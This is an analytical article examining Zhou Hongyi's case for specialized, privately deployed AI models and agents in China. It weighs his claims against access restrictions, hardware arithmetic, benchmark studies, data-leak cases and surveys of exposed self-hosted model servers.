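# Zhou Hongyi's case for specialized, privately deployed AI models and agents

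## Who is Zhou Hongyi, and what did Zhou first propose?

Zhou Hongyi is a Chinese internet entrepreneur and the chairman of 360 Security Technology, a Beijing security company that he co-founded in 2005 and that is still often called by its older name, Qihoo 360. The company became known for its antivirus software and web browser, and it added a search engine in 2012. Since 2023 Zhou has argued that Chinese enterprises and government bodies should run specialized AI on their own machines instead of relying on one general model. He first recommended small models for single industries, and later agents, systems in which a model plans steps and uses tools to carry out a task. Since October 2026 he has called this approach "sovereign AI". He is also a member of China's national political advisory body, the CPPCC, which can make proposals but passes no laws. GMT8 Press' *National Committee member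 of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, Zhou Hongyi* (2026) reports that, speaking as a member in March 2026, he argued that general models must become agents before industries can put AI to use. Some of his proposals are closely related to his company's business. For example, China Daily's *Zhou Hongyi, CPPCC member, founder and chairman of 360 Security Group* reports his call for a compulsory "collision test in digital space" for every smart vehicle sold in China.

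The United States has largely cut 360 off from American technology. In June 2020 the Department of Commerce put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organizations that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites a "significant risk" that 360 would become involved in procurement for military end-use in China, but it alleges no particular purchase. Sellers need a licence to supply the company with any item covered by US export rules, and officials refuse these licences by default. Relations were already poor. Two months before Washington announced the listing, 360 had accused the CIA of an 11-year spying campaign against Chinese targets, as the news site KrASIA reported. 360 therefore has its own reasons to distrust foreign suppliers. It also sells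 the kind of system that Zhou recommends, so his statements are evidence of his views but don't establish that his advice works.

### Models, and where they run

A large model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text or other data and can answer questions and follow instructions. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training repeatedly adjusts until the model's output fits the examples. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. A general model learns from broad data and will attempt any task, and the most capable general models at a given time are called frontier models. A specialized model, which Zhou usually calls a "vertical" model, serves one industry, organization or task.

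Almost everyone who builds a specialized language model starts with an existing one. Engineers usually post-train it, which means they continue its training on further examples, such as an insurer's past claims decisions, to shift its parameters towards the vocabulary and judgments of the field. Fine-tuning, one form of post-training, requires access to the parameters, which the developers of open-weight models publish for others to run and adapt.

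Private deployment means running a model on machines that the organization using it controls, so its data can stay within its network. This is a separate choice from specialization. A bank, for example, can run an unaltered general model in its own data centre or rent a specialized one from a cloud provider. Zhou's plan combines private deployment and specialization through small models, which are cheap both to adapt and to host.

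### Which general models a Chinese organization can use

Companies and government offices in China mostly can't use the leading American models, because the American laboratories that make them restrict access. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it supports its API, the interface through which other software calls a model. The list doesn't include China or Hong Kong, and OpenAI warns that it may block accounts used from unsupported countries. On 9 July 2024 it began enforcing this more strictly by blocking traffic from those countries, as Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) had reported it would. Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. Under its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a company more than half owned by firms headquartered in China may not use its models, wherever the company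 operates.

There is a lawful exception for some large groups. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although all three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). The sales break no US law because export controls apply to particular entities and locations, not to the technology (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026). A municipal government has no Singapore subsidiary, and 360 is itself named in the controls.

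Many Chinese developers instead use relay services, which pass their requests on to foreign models. China's Ministry of State Security warned about the risks of these services in June 2026. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that some operators kept user data on their servers without adequate encryption, and that the ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms. Alibaba went further by its own decision, banning its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026.

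China's rules on generative AI are looser for internal use than for public services. The interim measures, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), took effect six weeks after the last of Zhou's 2023 talks discussed below. They govern services offered to the public in China. A service that can sway public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator, and the authorities can act against foreign services that do not comply. But the measures exempt companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A hospital that runs a model only for its own staff is therefore exempt, though other laws on data and security still apply.

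Most organizations can still lawfully use a Chinese general model through its developer's cloud service or run an open-weight model on their own machines. Open-weight models are in good supply because most Chinese laboratories release their models in this form, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). When Zhou warns a Chinese audience against public models, then, the practical alternative to his plan is often a large Chinese model used through the cloud, and that is the fair comparison. Clients who follow his advice do not usually give up the best American model, because they could not lawfully use it anyway.

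### The case of 2023

Zhou first made his case in three talks within seven weeks, a few months after ChatGPT set off a rush of Chinese competitors. He was enthusiastic at first. In Tianjin on 18 May, he described GPT, OpenAI's series of models, as the start of an era of "super AI" and predicted that every city and government department in China would have its own large model, according to China Daily's *360 Security Group founder* (2023).

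By late June, at a World Internet Conference meeting in Nishan, Shandong province, Zhou had shifted his emphasis to what public models lacked. The financial news agency 經濟通 reported that he wanted to turn the large model from a know-it-all into an expert on one government, one industry or one enterprise. He also said the model should act as a "copilot" that assists employees while people keep the deciding role, and that it should not lead to mass layoffs.

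The fullest version came in Beijing on 2 July. Gao (2023), in *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity*, gives Zhou's list of four faults in public models as tools for an enterprise:

- They lack industry knowledge, because they have no connection to the organization's internal operations.
- They endanger data. Internal know-how that goes into the training of a public model can leak out of it.
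- Nobody can guarantee that what they write is true.
- Models with hundreds of billions of parameters are costly to train and to deploy.

Zhou proposed five remedies for these problems. Companies should gather data from their industry and train models on their own knowledge. They should use several specialized models instead of one for all tasks, keep those models small, and deploy them privately.

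Zhou's five remedies do not match the faults one to one. Industry data, internal training and the use of several specialized models all address the lack of knowledge. Small size addresses cost, and private deployment addresses leakage, though how well it does so is a separate question. None of the five directly addresses false content. Training on field data may reduce a model's errors within the field, but a small private model can still invent a regulation or a part number, and it will do so in the company's own terminology. Zhou's answer to false content was the one he had given at Nishan, that a person should decide, which is sensible advice but applies equally to a general model in the cloud.

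Some of the faults also have different causes. Leakage, as Zhou describes it, happens because an outside company runs and trains the model, while the cost is high because the model is big. An organization worried only about leakage could run a large general model on its own machines, if it could afford them, and one worried only about cost could use a small model over the cloud. The case for making all of Zhou's changes at once assumes that most clients have all these worries and cannot afford large machines, which was probably true of many clients in 2023.

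Zhou's prediction from Tianjin has only partly come true. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that companies had developed and Chinese provincial and local governments had deployed. Central policy has since leaned toward shared systems. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission issued guidelines for AI in government work, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Releases Guidelines to Direct the Implementation of AI in Government Work* (2025). The guidelines urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as the levels above them, according to the summary accompanying *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A county office that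 shares the province's model does not have its own, but it may still have its own data attached to the shared system, which would keep part of what Zhou had in mind.

### The version of 2024

Sixteen months after the Beijing talk, Zhou repeated the argument at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He told Zheng (2024), in *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path*, that he had been excited about general models the year before but had come to see that they reach only the level of an undergraduate, not a specialist. One reason he gave was that a general model has to train on nearly everything public on the internet, and much of that is poor. The other was that China lagged mainly in computing power, because of limits on chips, but had a diverse industrial base to draw on. Only giants with the resources of Alibaba or Baidu needed to follow OpenAI, he said.

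The undergraduate comparison was arguable for the models of November 2024. General models have since become far more capable, so this part of the argument needs revising. Zhou made a narrower complaint in another interview at the same conference, and it still holds. The complaint was that a general model impresses people at first, but close questioning shows that it lacks knowledge of the particular business. Greater capability alone does not fix this, because even a better model hasn't been given the company's files. Whether the fix is to train a specialized model or simply to give the files to a general one is a separate question.

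The second interview, *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* (任 and 杨, 2024), also contains the clearest statement of Zhou's proposal. Zhou saw two ways to develop large models. Laboratories could keep making them bigger, or a company could take a general model of about ten billion parameters, or even several billion, train it on data from the relevant field, and use the resulting model for one specialized problem. The second approach would spare most companies the race for computing power and data.

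Zhou's recipe for a specialized model starts from a general one, and the quality of the result depends partly on the quality of that base. His approach therefore depends on the companies that build general models, and those who follow it gain whenever one of the giants releases a better small model. Zhou did not deny this. Leaving general models to Alibaba and Baidu is a division of labour that works as long as those firms keep publishing their parameters.

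### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Zhou cited three of Google's systems as evidence that specialization works: AlphaGo for the board game Go, AlphaFold for protein structure, and AlphaChip for chip layout. All three are impressive and narrow, but they are weak evidence for his approach because none is a small language model adapted to a particular field.

AlphaGo, AlphaFold and AlphaChip each had a structure and training designed for a particular task. In AlphaGo, which was built to play only Go, one network proposed promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. The networks learned first from records of human games and then from games the program played against itself. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence of building blocks with related sequences and predicts the position of each atom. It learned from structures that biologists had measured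 in the laboratory. AlphaChip learned by trial and error to place a chip's components so that the wiring stays short and uncrowded.

Each of these tasks also came with a score. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one, and the length of a chip's wiring is a number. A program that can score its own attempts can keep improving, far beyond the human examples it began with if the task allows. Little of the office and government work that Zhou wants to automate can be scored this way. There is no agreed score for a reply to a citizen's complaint, and a model trained on a few thousand old replies mainly learns to write like the people who wrote them.

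The analogy does support the weaker claim that a narrow system can beat a general one at a well-defined task with plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Some industrial problems fit that description, such as spotting defects on a production line, and for those the lesson of AlphaGo may well be to build a dedicated system without a language model. The three examples do not clearly show that this approach needs less computing power, because they all came from Google, which had the resources that Zhou said most Chinese companies should not try to match.

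### One or two graphics cards

Zhou's last claim at Wuzhen was that developers should make models that a client can run on one or two graphics cards, the processors that do most of the computing for AI. We can test whether this is feasible with simple arithmetic, because a model has to fit in the cards' memory to run at a useful speed. The memory needed for the parameters is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Parameters commonly take up two bytes each, but engineers can round them to one byte or half a byte with some loss of accuracy.

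| Parameters | 2 bytes each | 1 byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 10 billion | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 100 GB | 50 GB |

A model of 7 or 10 billion parameters fits on a card with 24 GB of memory without any rounding. A model of 100 billion would need nine such cards, or three with 80 GB each. So the claim holds for the sizes Zhou named. But the contrast with big models is smaller than it looks, because the 100-billion model also fits on a single 80 GB card if its parameters are rounded to half a byte each.

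These figures leave out working memory. A model stores intermediate numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a conversation so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. A typical older design with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and stores two sets of 4,096 numbers per layer, or 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers per token. At 2 bytes each, they take about half a megabyte. A 4,000-token conversation therefore takes about 2.1 GB, and ten at the same time take 21 GB, more than the model itself. Two 24 GB cards could hold the model and about sixteen such conversations. Newer designs store several times less, but one or two cards still suit a department better than a ministry where thousands of people ask questions at once.

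The claim is also about running the model, and training it takes far more memory. A common method of post-training uses about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for the direction in which it should move, and 12 for a more precise copy and running averages that steady the process. For 7 billion parameters, that comes to 112 GB, not counting working memory. Other methods need much less because they leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small added set. An organization that wants to train all the parameters but owns only two small cards has to rent machines or hire a supplier, and its data then leaves the building unless the supplier brings the equipment in.

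## Why did the advice move from small models to agents, and does specialization work?

In 2023 and 2024 Zhou Hongyi told companies to train small models on their own data. By March 2026 he was telling them they did not need to train a model and should build specialized agents on models others had published. In October 2026 his advice included training again, this time as an addition to the agent.

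### From models to agents

In May 2025 Zhou recommended models and agents together. *周鸿祎清华论坛谈AI发展趋势* (古, 2025) reports a talk at a Tsinghua University forum in Chongqing, where he predicted that most organizations outside the leading technology firms would concentrate on vertical models. He said 360's own models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, ran on an ordinary computer with a graphics card and, by the company's own figure, kept more than 70% of the capability of models 10 to 100 times their size. The hardware claim is doubtful at the upper end, since 70 billion parameters take up 35 GB even at half a byte each. Zhou also said that general agents were showing their limits in professional work and that the future lay with professional agents. He added that Chinese open-source models had brought the cost of a model down to almost nothing, which already weakened the case for training one's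 own.

By July he was naming products. 360 Tech Engineering's *Why Specialized AI Agents Will Outpace General Ones*, a summary of a speech at the China Internet Conference, mentions agents for accounting, clerical work and contract approval. In September he explained why a general model would not be enough. According to GMT8 Press' *Zhou Hongyi said that bigger models are not necessarily better* (2025), he said no model can tell you how to build an aircraft engine, because experts and companies hold that knowledge and have not put it on the internet. He added that no model could write antivirus software either. His own remarks on Anthropic's Mythos, discussed below, show that the antivirus example no longer holds up well.

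Zhou changed his advice in an interview in March 2026. He said that companies don't need to train even industry models, because there is too little data, and should build professional agents on base models instead. He cited the quality of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In 2023 and 2024 he had recommended training on an organization's own data, as one of several remedies in Beijing and as the core of his approach at Wuzhen. He still recommended specialized systems that use the organization's own knowledge and run on its own machines.

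Whether a company has too little data depends on what it wants to train. Training a language model from scratch takes far more text than any one company has. Adapting an existing model takes much less. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives a rule of thumb of 10,000 to 100,000 examples. That is still a lot for many firms, because someone has to label the examples. *面向数智商务的大模型垂域化关键技术研究* (高, 刘 and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese review of how to adapt large models to industries, notes that labelling in a specialized field requires experts and is hard to scale up. So Zhou's reason is too strong as a general rule, though it is probably right for a company with a few hundred relevant files.

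Post-training on private data reappeared seven months later. 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI*, an interview from 14 October 2026, includes it as one stage in the spread of what Zhou calls sovereign models. On 23 October, 财经网's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026), an article labelled as company publicity, described a 360 system that lets clients post-train a model on their own data. That week, Zhou said publicly only that companies no longer had to train a large model from scratch, according to 澎湃新闻's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026).

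The March and October positions are consistent if a company deploys an agent before it trains a small model. The agent's records of what it read, what it answered and what people corrected give the company training data it did not have before. Belcak and colleagues recommend this order. They would log an agent's calls, remove sensitive details, group the calls into recurring tasks and then fine-tune a small model for each group. A company that approves 40 contracts each working day would collect 10,000 examples in about a year.

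### How to specialize an agent without retraining

Contract approval shows how this works. Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to review draft supply contracts before a manager signs them. Its engineers take an open-weight model as it is and build around it:

1. They write instructions, a text that the model receives with every request. It describes the job and the company's rules, for example that the finance director must approve payment terms longer than 60 days.
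2. They connect the company's documents through retrieval. A program cuts policies and past contracts into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new contract arrives, the program converts its clauses in the same way, finds the closest stored passages and adds them to what the model reads. The model can then compare a liability clause with the company's policy on liability.
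3. They provide tools. To check a supplier, the model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software looks the supplier up in the company's register, and the answer goes back to the model.
4. They set the workflow: extract the terms, compare them with policy, look up the supplier and the budget, draft an opinion, send it to the right manager.
5. They add checks that do not rely on the model. Software can confirm that each clause the agent quotes really occurs in the contract and that the amounts add up. Above a certain value, a person decides. Before launch, the team runs the agent on old contracts whose outcome it knows.

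None of these steps changes the model's parameters. When a better open-weight model appears, the company can swap it in, run the tests again and keep everything else, but it would have to repeat any post-training. Because Chinese laboratories release new models so often, this seems a better argument for the change of advice than the shortage of data.

The fourth step is organizational as well as technical. In June 2026 Zhou described companies where everyone used AI but the organization was no faster, because the product managers, programmers and testers each used it inside the old procedure. AGI-Signal (2026) reported in *周鸿祎一小时密集输出*, for the technology site 钛媒体, that he compared this to putting the most advanced engine on a horse cart. For example, a contract agent that drafts an opinion in a minute saves little time if the opinion then waits a week for a committee.

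Post-training would teach the model what is hard to write down. The company's lawyers may accept an unusual indemnity from one kind of supplier and refuse it from another without ever stating the rule, and a model trained on thousands of their decisions can pick up the pattern. It also learns the required output format, so the instructions can be shorter and a smaller model may be enough. LoRA, a common memory-saving method, trains only a very small addition to the model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table of about 16.8 million parameters, engineers might train two 4,096 × 32 tables totaling 262,144 parameters, or 1.6% of the original. Post-training is a poor way to supply facts that change, such as this year's price list. Retrieval is better for those because someone only has to replace the document.

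*MedMeta* (2026) tested how much medical training adds once retrieval is in place. It compared Google's general model Gemma with its medically trained relative, MedGemma, at writing the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. When neither model had the source documents, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. When both had them, neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference. This is one task in one field, but it supports Zhou's position of March 2026 over his position of 2024.

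### The case for cheap inference chips

An agent calls its model many times for each task, so the cost of inference (running a trained model) matters more than it did for chatbots. In his May 2025 talk, Zhou said that demand for computing power was shifting from initial training towards inference. In October 2026 he told 钛媒体 that computing power was now China's bottleneck, and proposed using American chips for training as a stopgap and Chinese chips for inference. He also expects companies and homes to consume more than half of all tokens internally. If he is right, who can afford to run AI locally will depend largely on the price of inference chips.

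The technical part of this is sound. Training a frontier model takes thousands of fast chips that constantly exchange data, while a small model can run on one. The chip must read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token, so the speed for a single user depends mostly on how fast the memory is. A card that reads 500 GB per second can read a model of 10 billion parameters, at one byte each, 50 times a second. That limits output to about 50 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. A manufacturer without access to the most advanced production lines can still build a useful chip for running small models. Software also helps. DeepSeek's DeepInfer, which prompted Zhou's remarks of 23 October, keeps a machine's main processor and graphics cards working at the same time.

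But cheap inference also makes it affordable to host a large general model privately, which removes one reason for choosing a small one. Cloud companies can also buy the same chips and keep them busier. Belcak and colleagues consider this last objection serious and call the question open.

### Narrow tasks

The best-known early attempt at a specialized language model was BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg presented in March 2023. About half of its training text was financial, and it beat open general models of similar size on financial tests. Xianzhi Li and colleagues then compared its published results with those of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month with no special training in finance. GPT-4 did better on most of the tests, including questions that require arithmetic on company reports, but BloombergGPT was better at identifying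 the names of people and organizations. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, whereas Zhou's 2024 approach starts from an existing model and costs far less, so BloombergGPT is only indirect evidence against it.

Belcak and colleagues make the modern case for small models in the NVIDIA paper. They argue that an agent uses a narrow part of what a language model can do, reading one kind of input and answering in one format, and that a fine-tuned model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters can handle this. Serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They estimated that specialized small models could replace larger ones in 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. They based this estimate on what each agent does and did not test it by replacing any models.

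In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) measured one such task, which is close to the contract example. They tested Olava Extract, a post-trained legal model from their employer, Onit, on 24 public contracts. Each model had to extract up to 26 items per contract, such as the parties, the payment term and the governing law, and lawyers had labelled 508 correct answers. The F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found, and a perfect score is 1.

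| Model | F1 | Published cost per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.842 | $0.018 in a batch, $0.147 one at a time |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.820 | $0.187 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.817 | $0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | $0.456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.783 | $0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.779 | $0.262 |

The specialized model, Olava Extract, came first, but its lead is small enough that it could be due to chance. If we treat its score as a simple proportion of 508 answers, the sampling error is about 0.016, and its lead over Gemini is 0.022. The general models were also given no examples, while Olava Extract had trained on 89,517 labels written by a frontier model. These results suggest that the two kinds of model were about equally accurate.

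The cost advantage is also less certain than it looks. Onit ran its model on two H200 cards at $4.01 per card-hour, and the batch of 24 contracts took 6 minutes 27 seconds. One card for that time costs $0.43, or $0.018 per contract, so the published figure appears to count only one of the two cards. With both, a contract costs about $0.036 in a batch, which is still a fifth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost. Processed one at a time, each contract costs about $0.29, more than with four of the five general models. Idle time matters even more. Renting two such cards all year costs about $70,000, which would cover some 375,000 contracts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, or roughly a thousand a day. A bank might have that many, but most manufacturers don't.

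At low volumes, the saving from using a small model can be trivial. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) presents a medical agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model as a cheaper choice than frontier models. Processing 10,000 cases a year would cost $72 with the agent, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. No hospital would maintain its own model to save $56 a year, but it might do so to keep patient data in the building.

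Other results for narrow work are stronger. *Exstill* (2026), a design for an inference chip, reports that a post-trained model of 8 billion parameters beat one of 402 billion at choosing the right tool from more than ten thousand. Small models sometimes need no special training. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, gave 16 unmodified open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5 the same 30 tool-use tasks. The best small model, a Gemma model of 26 billion parameters, passed 60.0% of runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. Each successful run cost $0.0022 with the Gemma model on an office computer and $0.0327 with GPT-5. Both were nearly perfect on tasks that needed a single tool call. On long plans with several constraints to track, GPT-5 passed 10% of runs and the Gemma model passed none. GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, so the gap between small and frontier models on long tasks is probably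 wider today. The *AgentFloor* results favour small local models, but they aren't evidence for specialization because the models were unmodified.

### Long and open-ended tasks

The length of a task changes the economics. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, answer the NVIDIA argument by counting the cost of each completed task where earlier comparisons had counted the cost of each call. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ and needs 1/pⁿ attempts on average. Take a small model that is right 95% of the time and a large one that is right 99% of the time and uses ten times the energy. Over 20 steps the small model needs 2.8 attempts and the large one 1.2, so the small model's advantage shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold. The two are equal when

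n = ln(10) / ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 56 steps,

and beyond that the large model is cheaper. Siraj and Barbati tested this with 15 open-weight models on two artificial tasks. At 20 steps, a model of 3 billion parameters used a tenth of the energy per completed task that a model of 27 billion did. At 100 steps, one of 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one of 8 billion.

The formula assumes that any failure means starting over. A workflow with a check after each step can repeat just the failed step, which keeps small models competitive over longer tasks. A small model is comfortably suited to Zhou's contract agent, which has perhaps ten steps and a person at the end, but it may not suit an agent that is given a goal and has to work out the steps itself.

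Specialized models do worse when the work calls for broad understanding. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about real experiments, four science models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%, though the two groups also differed in size and training. In *ELBench* (2026), a test for teaching, two education models led neither of the education sections and came last on the one that required higher judgment. The paper's explanation is that much teaching material is public, so a stronger general model may already have learned most of what the extra training was meant to add.

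*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The version fine-tuned for medicine understood medical jargon less well than the general one and was more overconfident about it. Size can't explain the difference, since both versions are equally large. Careless post-training can therefore do harm even in the field it is meant for, so a company that post-trains a model should keep the original for comparison.

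General models may differ more in overall ability than in which subjects they are good at. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) gave each model one number for ability and each question one for difficulty, and these numbers predicted well which models would answer which questions correctly. Allowing for up to eight kinds of specialization reduced the prediction error only from 0.27 to 0.24. This result covers only the models tested, and the paper cites other work in which specialization can still matter for the choice among frontier models. A company considering renting one model for law and another for engineering should therefore compare them on its own tasks.

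Together, the studies support specialized small models for short, repeated tasks with a fixed output and enough volume to keep the hardware in use. For open-ended work, a strong general model given the organization's documents is usually better, which is close to what Zhou recommended in March 2026.

### Mythos

The hardest case for Zhou's argument comes from his own industry. At 360's security conference in June 2026, he said that Anthropic had built its model Mythos to understand and write code better, and that its ability to find flaws an attacker could exploit had emerged as a by-product. He estimated that it multiplied the number of flaws found by 100 and cut the cost by a factor of about 100. AGI-Signal quotes him as concluding that model makers would mercilessly eliminate traditional security vendors. He compared the vendors to chewing gum makers, who lost sales in China because of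 mobile payment rather than a rival gum company, as shoppers no longer took a packet in place of small change.

If Zhou is right, a general skill overtook a specialist trade that had collected its own data and expertise for decades. Finding flaws is one of the open-ended tasks on which general models do well, because each program is different and the work is largely understanding unfamiliar code. Zhou argued in September 2025 that specialists hold knowledge the internet lacks. That knowledge did not protect this field, but it may still protect others. A model can read code and test its conclusions on a computer, but it can't learn a factory's maintenance history from public text.

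Zhou responded that China must have its own Mythos, kept under control and open only to authorized organizations, because unrestricted access would let anyone launch attacks. Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". He also defended specialization in a new form, arguing that China needs a team of specialized agents rather than a single super-powerful AI, as Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports. 360 presented a system built this way. In TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, Zhou concedes that the system trails American models by 20 to 30% in capability but prefers a professional team to one "genius hacker".

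The first half of this answer, about access, gives China a reason to build such a system even if the American one is better, but it doesn't show that specialists win. The second half could work for some flaws. If one agent has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, 100 independent attempts will find it 63% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to miss the same things, and if none of them can understand the code, adding more won't help. The base model then limits what the team can find, and Zhou told 钛媒体 in October that 360 would not compete in base models. It would concentrate on agent platforms and AI security, though he expects model makers to take over the AI security business.

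## Does private deployment keep data safe and agents under control?

Zhou often recommends private deployment to address three worries: that internal data will leak, that a supplier will gain power over its client, and that an AI system will do something nobody asked for. It helps a good deal to prevent leaks to the supplier, but it only partly reduces dependence on the supplier and does very little to prevent unrequested actions.

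### Where a query can leak

Suppose an insurer's employee asks an AI assistant whether a policy covers a claim. The question goes through the same steps whether the model runs in the cloud or on the insurer's own machines.

| Step | Cloud service | Private deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The employee types the question | Spyware on the computer can copy it | Same risk |
| Software adds passages from internal files | It may add files the employee has no right to see | Same risk |
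| The request travels to the model | Over the internet, normally in encrypted form | Over the internal network |
| The model reads the request | On the supplier's machine, usually in readable form | On the insurer's machine |
| The system stores a record | On the supplier's disks, under the supplier's terms | On the insurer's disks |
| An agent uses a tool, such as web search | The search terms can reveal internal data | Same risk |

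Zhou's argument concerns the three middle steps after the files are added, where customers' data has been exposed. The Chinese security company Qianxin (2025) described two cases from January 2025 alone in its company magazine. Researchers found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million records, including users' prompts. The British software company Sage suspended its accounting assistant because the assistant's answers contained other customers' data, such as invoices. Customers could have done little to prevent either failure.

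Zhou's 2023 warning about leaks through training is also fair. Private deployment keeps such leaks from reaching outsiders, but data can still leak between employees. A model post-trained on everyone's files may reveal a colleague's salary to any employee who asks, because the files' access rights don't carry over to the model's parameters. Retrieval is safer for such material, since software can check the employee's rights before passing a document to the model.

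A local agent may keep its program, files and memory on a company laptop but send every request to a model in the cloud. Zhou himself has warned that such an agent still uploads its prompts. If the agent uses retrieval, those prompts contain the passages that the company wanted to keep in-house.

Some leaks involve no technical failure. Staff in Samsung's chip division entered equipment measurements, production yields and meeting contents into ChatGPT, according to the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告* (2024). A private model prevents this only if employees use it. If the private model is clearly worse than a public chatbot, some employees will keep using the chatbot unless the company blocks it.

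The Beijing report also shows organizations deciding where their data can be used based on how sensitive it is. In a contest where AI companies built systems for local institutions, Bank of Beijing and Beijing Friendship Hospital let contestants use their data only on the institution's premises. Peking Union Medical College Hospital let them take its data away because it contained medical literature, guidelines, exam questions and sample records, but no patients' clinical information. The two hospitals face much the same privacy rules, so a client may well need private deployment for one task and not for another.

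### Servers left open to the internet

An organization that runs its own model also has to secure it. Qianxin reported in February 2025 that 88.9% of the privately deployed models found by its internet-scanning platform were open to the internet without a login, so anyone could use them and in some cases delete them. The platform can't detect servers behind a firewall, so the share among all private deployments must be lower, and may be far lower.

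Other scans have looked for Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 exposed servers in an early count. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found 12,269 with no login in February 2026, including 1,712 in China. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that Censys and the security company SentinelOne together counted 175,000, nearly a third of them in China. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) put the figure at over 300,000 by May 2026. A 25-fold rise between February and May is unlikely, so most of the gap probably comes from how each group searched and what it counted.

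Many of these machines are probably experiments. Malware Patrol's *Over 14,000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* reports that 38.1% of the servers in its sample held a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop and too weak for most office work. Many of the servers Censys found were at cloud and hosting companies rather than in their operators' own data centres. But 48% of the 175,000 servers supported tool calls, which may let an intruder run code or reach other systems as well as use the model.

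NSFOCUS's *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)* treats the exposure as a configuration fault. Ollama has no login by default, which becomes a problem when someone opens it to the public network. A competent administrator could close most of these servers to strangers with a firewall and a login. Those measures don't remove flaws in the software itself, which Tencent's *Local deployment of DeepSeek carries risks* (2026) found to be common in tools for running models locally. Tencent sells cloud services and has an interest in saying so, but private deployments do need someone to install updates.

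We find the reply convincing for a bank but less so for a county hospital with two IT staff. None of the scans measured how often data leaked, so they can't show that private deployments leak more than cloud services. A mistake on a private server also usually exposes only one client, while a cloud supplier's can expose thousands at once.

### Sovereign AI

In October 2026 Zhou described "sovereign AI" to 澎湃新闻 as AI over which the user has the controlling say, at five levels: the state, the institution, the enterprise, the person and household, and the device. He complained that many companies use "rented" AI, where the model, the computing power and the platform all belong to someone else. He compared this to depending on a tap that another party controls, since the company has to accept price rises and its business may stop if the service changes. He sees a further problem with agents,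 because whoever owns the data they process and the experience they build up owns a core asset of the company.

He had given 钛媒体 a forecast nine days earlier. Sovereign models would first serve countries in China's Belt and Road programme (stage 1.0) and then run privately inside American institutions (2.0). Companies would post-train specialized models on their own data (3.0), and the models would then enter living rooms (4.0) and finally robots and self-driving cars (5.0). Zhou tied this forecast to the success of Chinese open-source models, so it is largely about where those models will spread. A government that runs a Chinese model on its own machines controls its data and daily operations, but it is only partly sovereign because it relies on a Chinese laboratory to release the next version.

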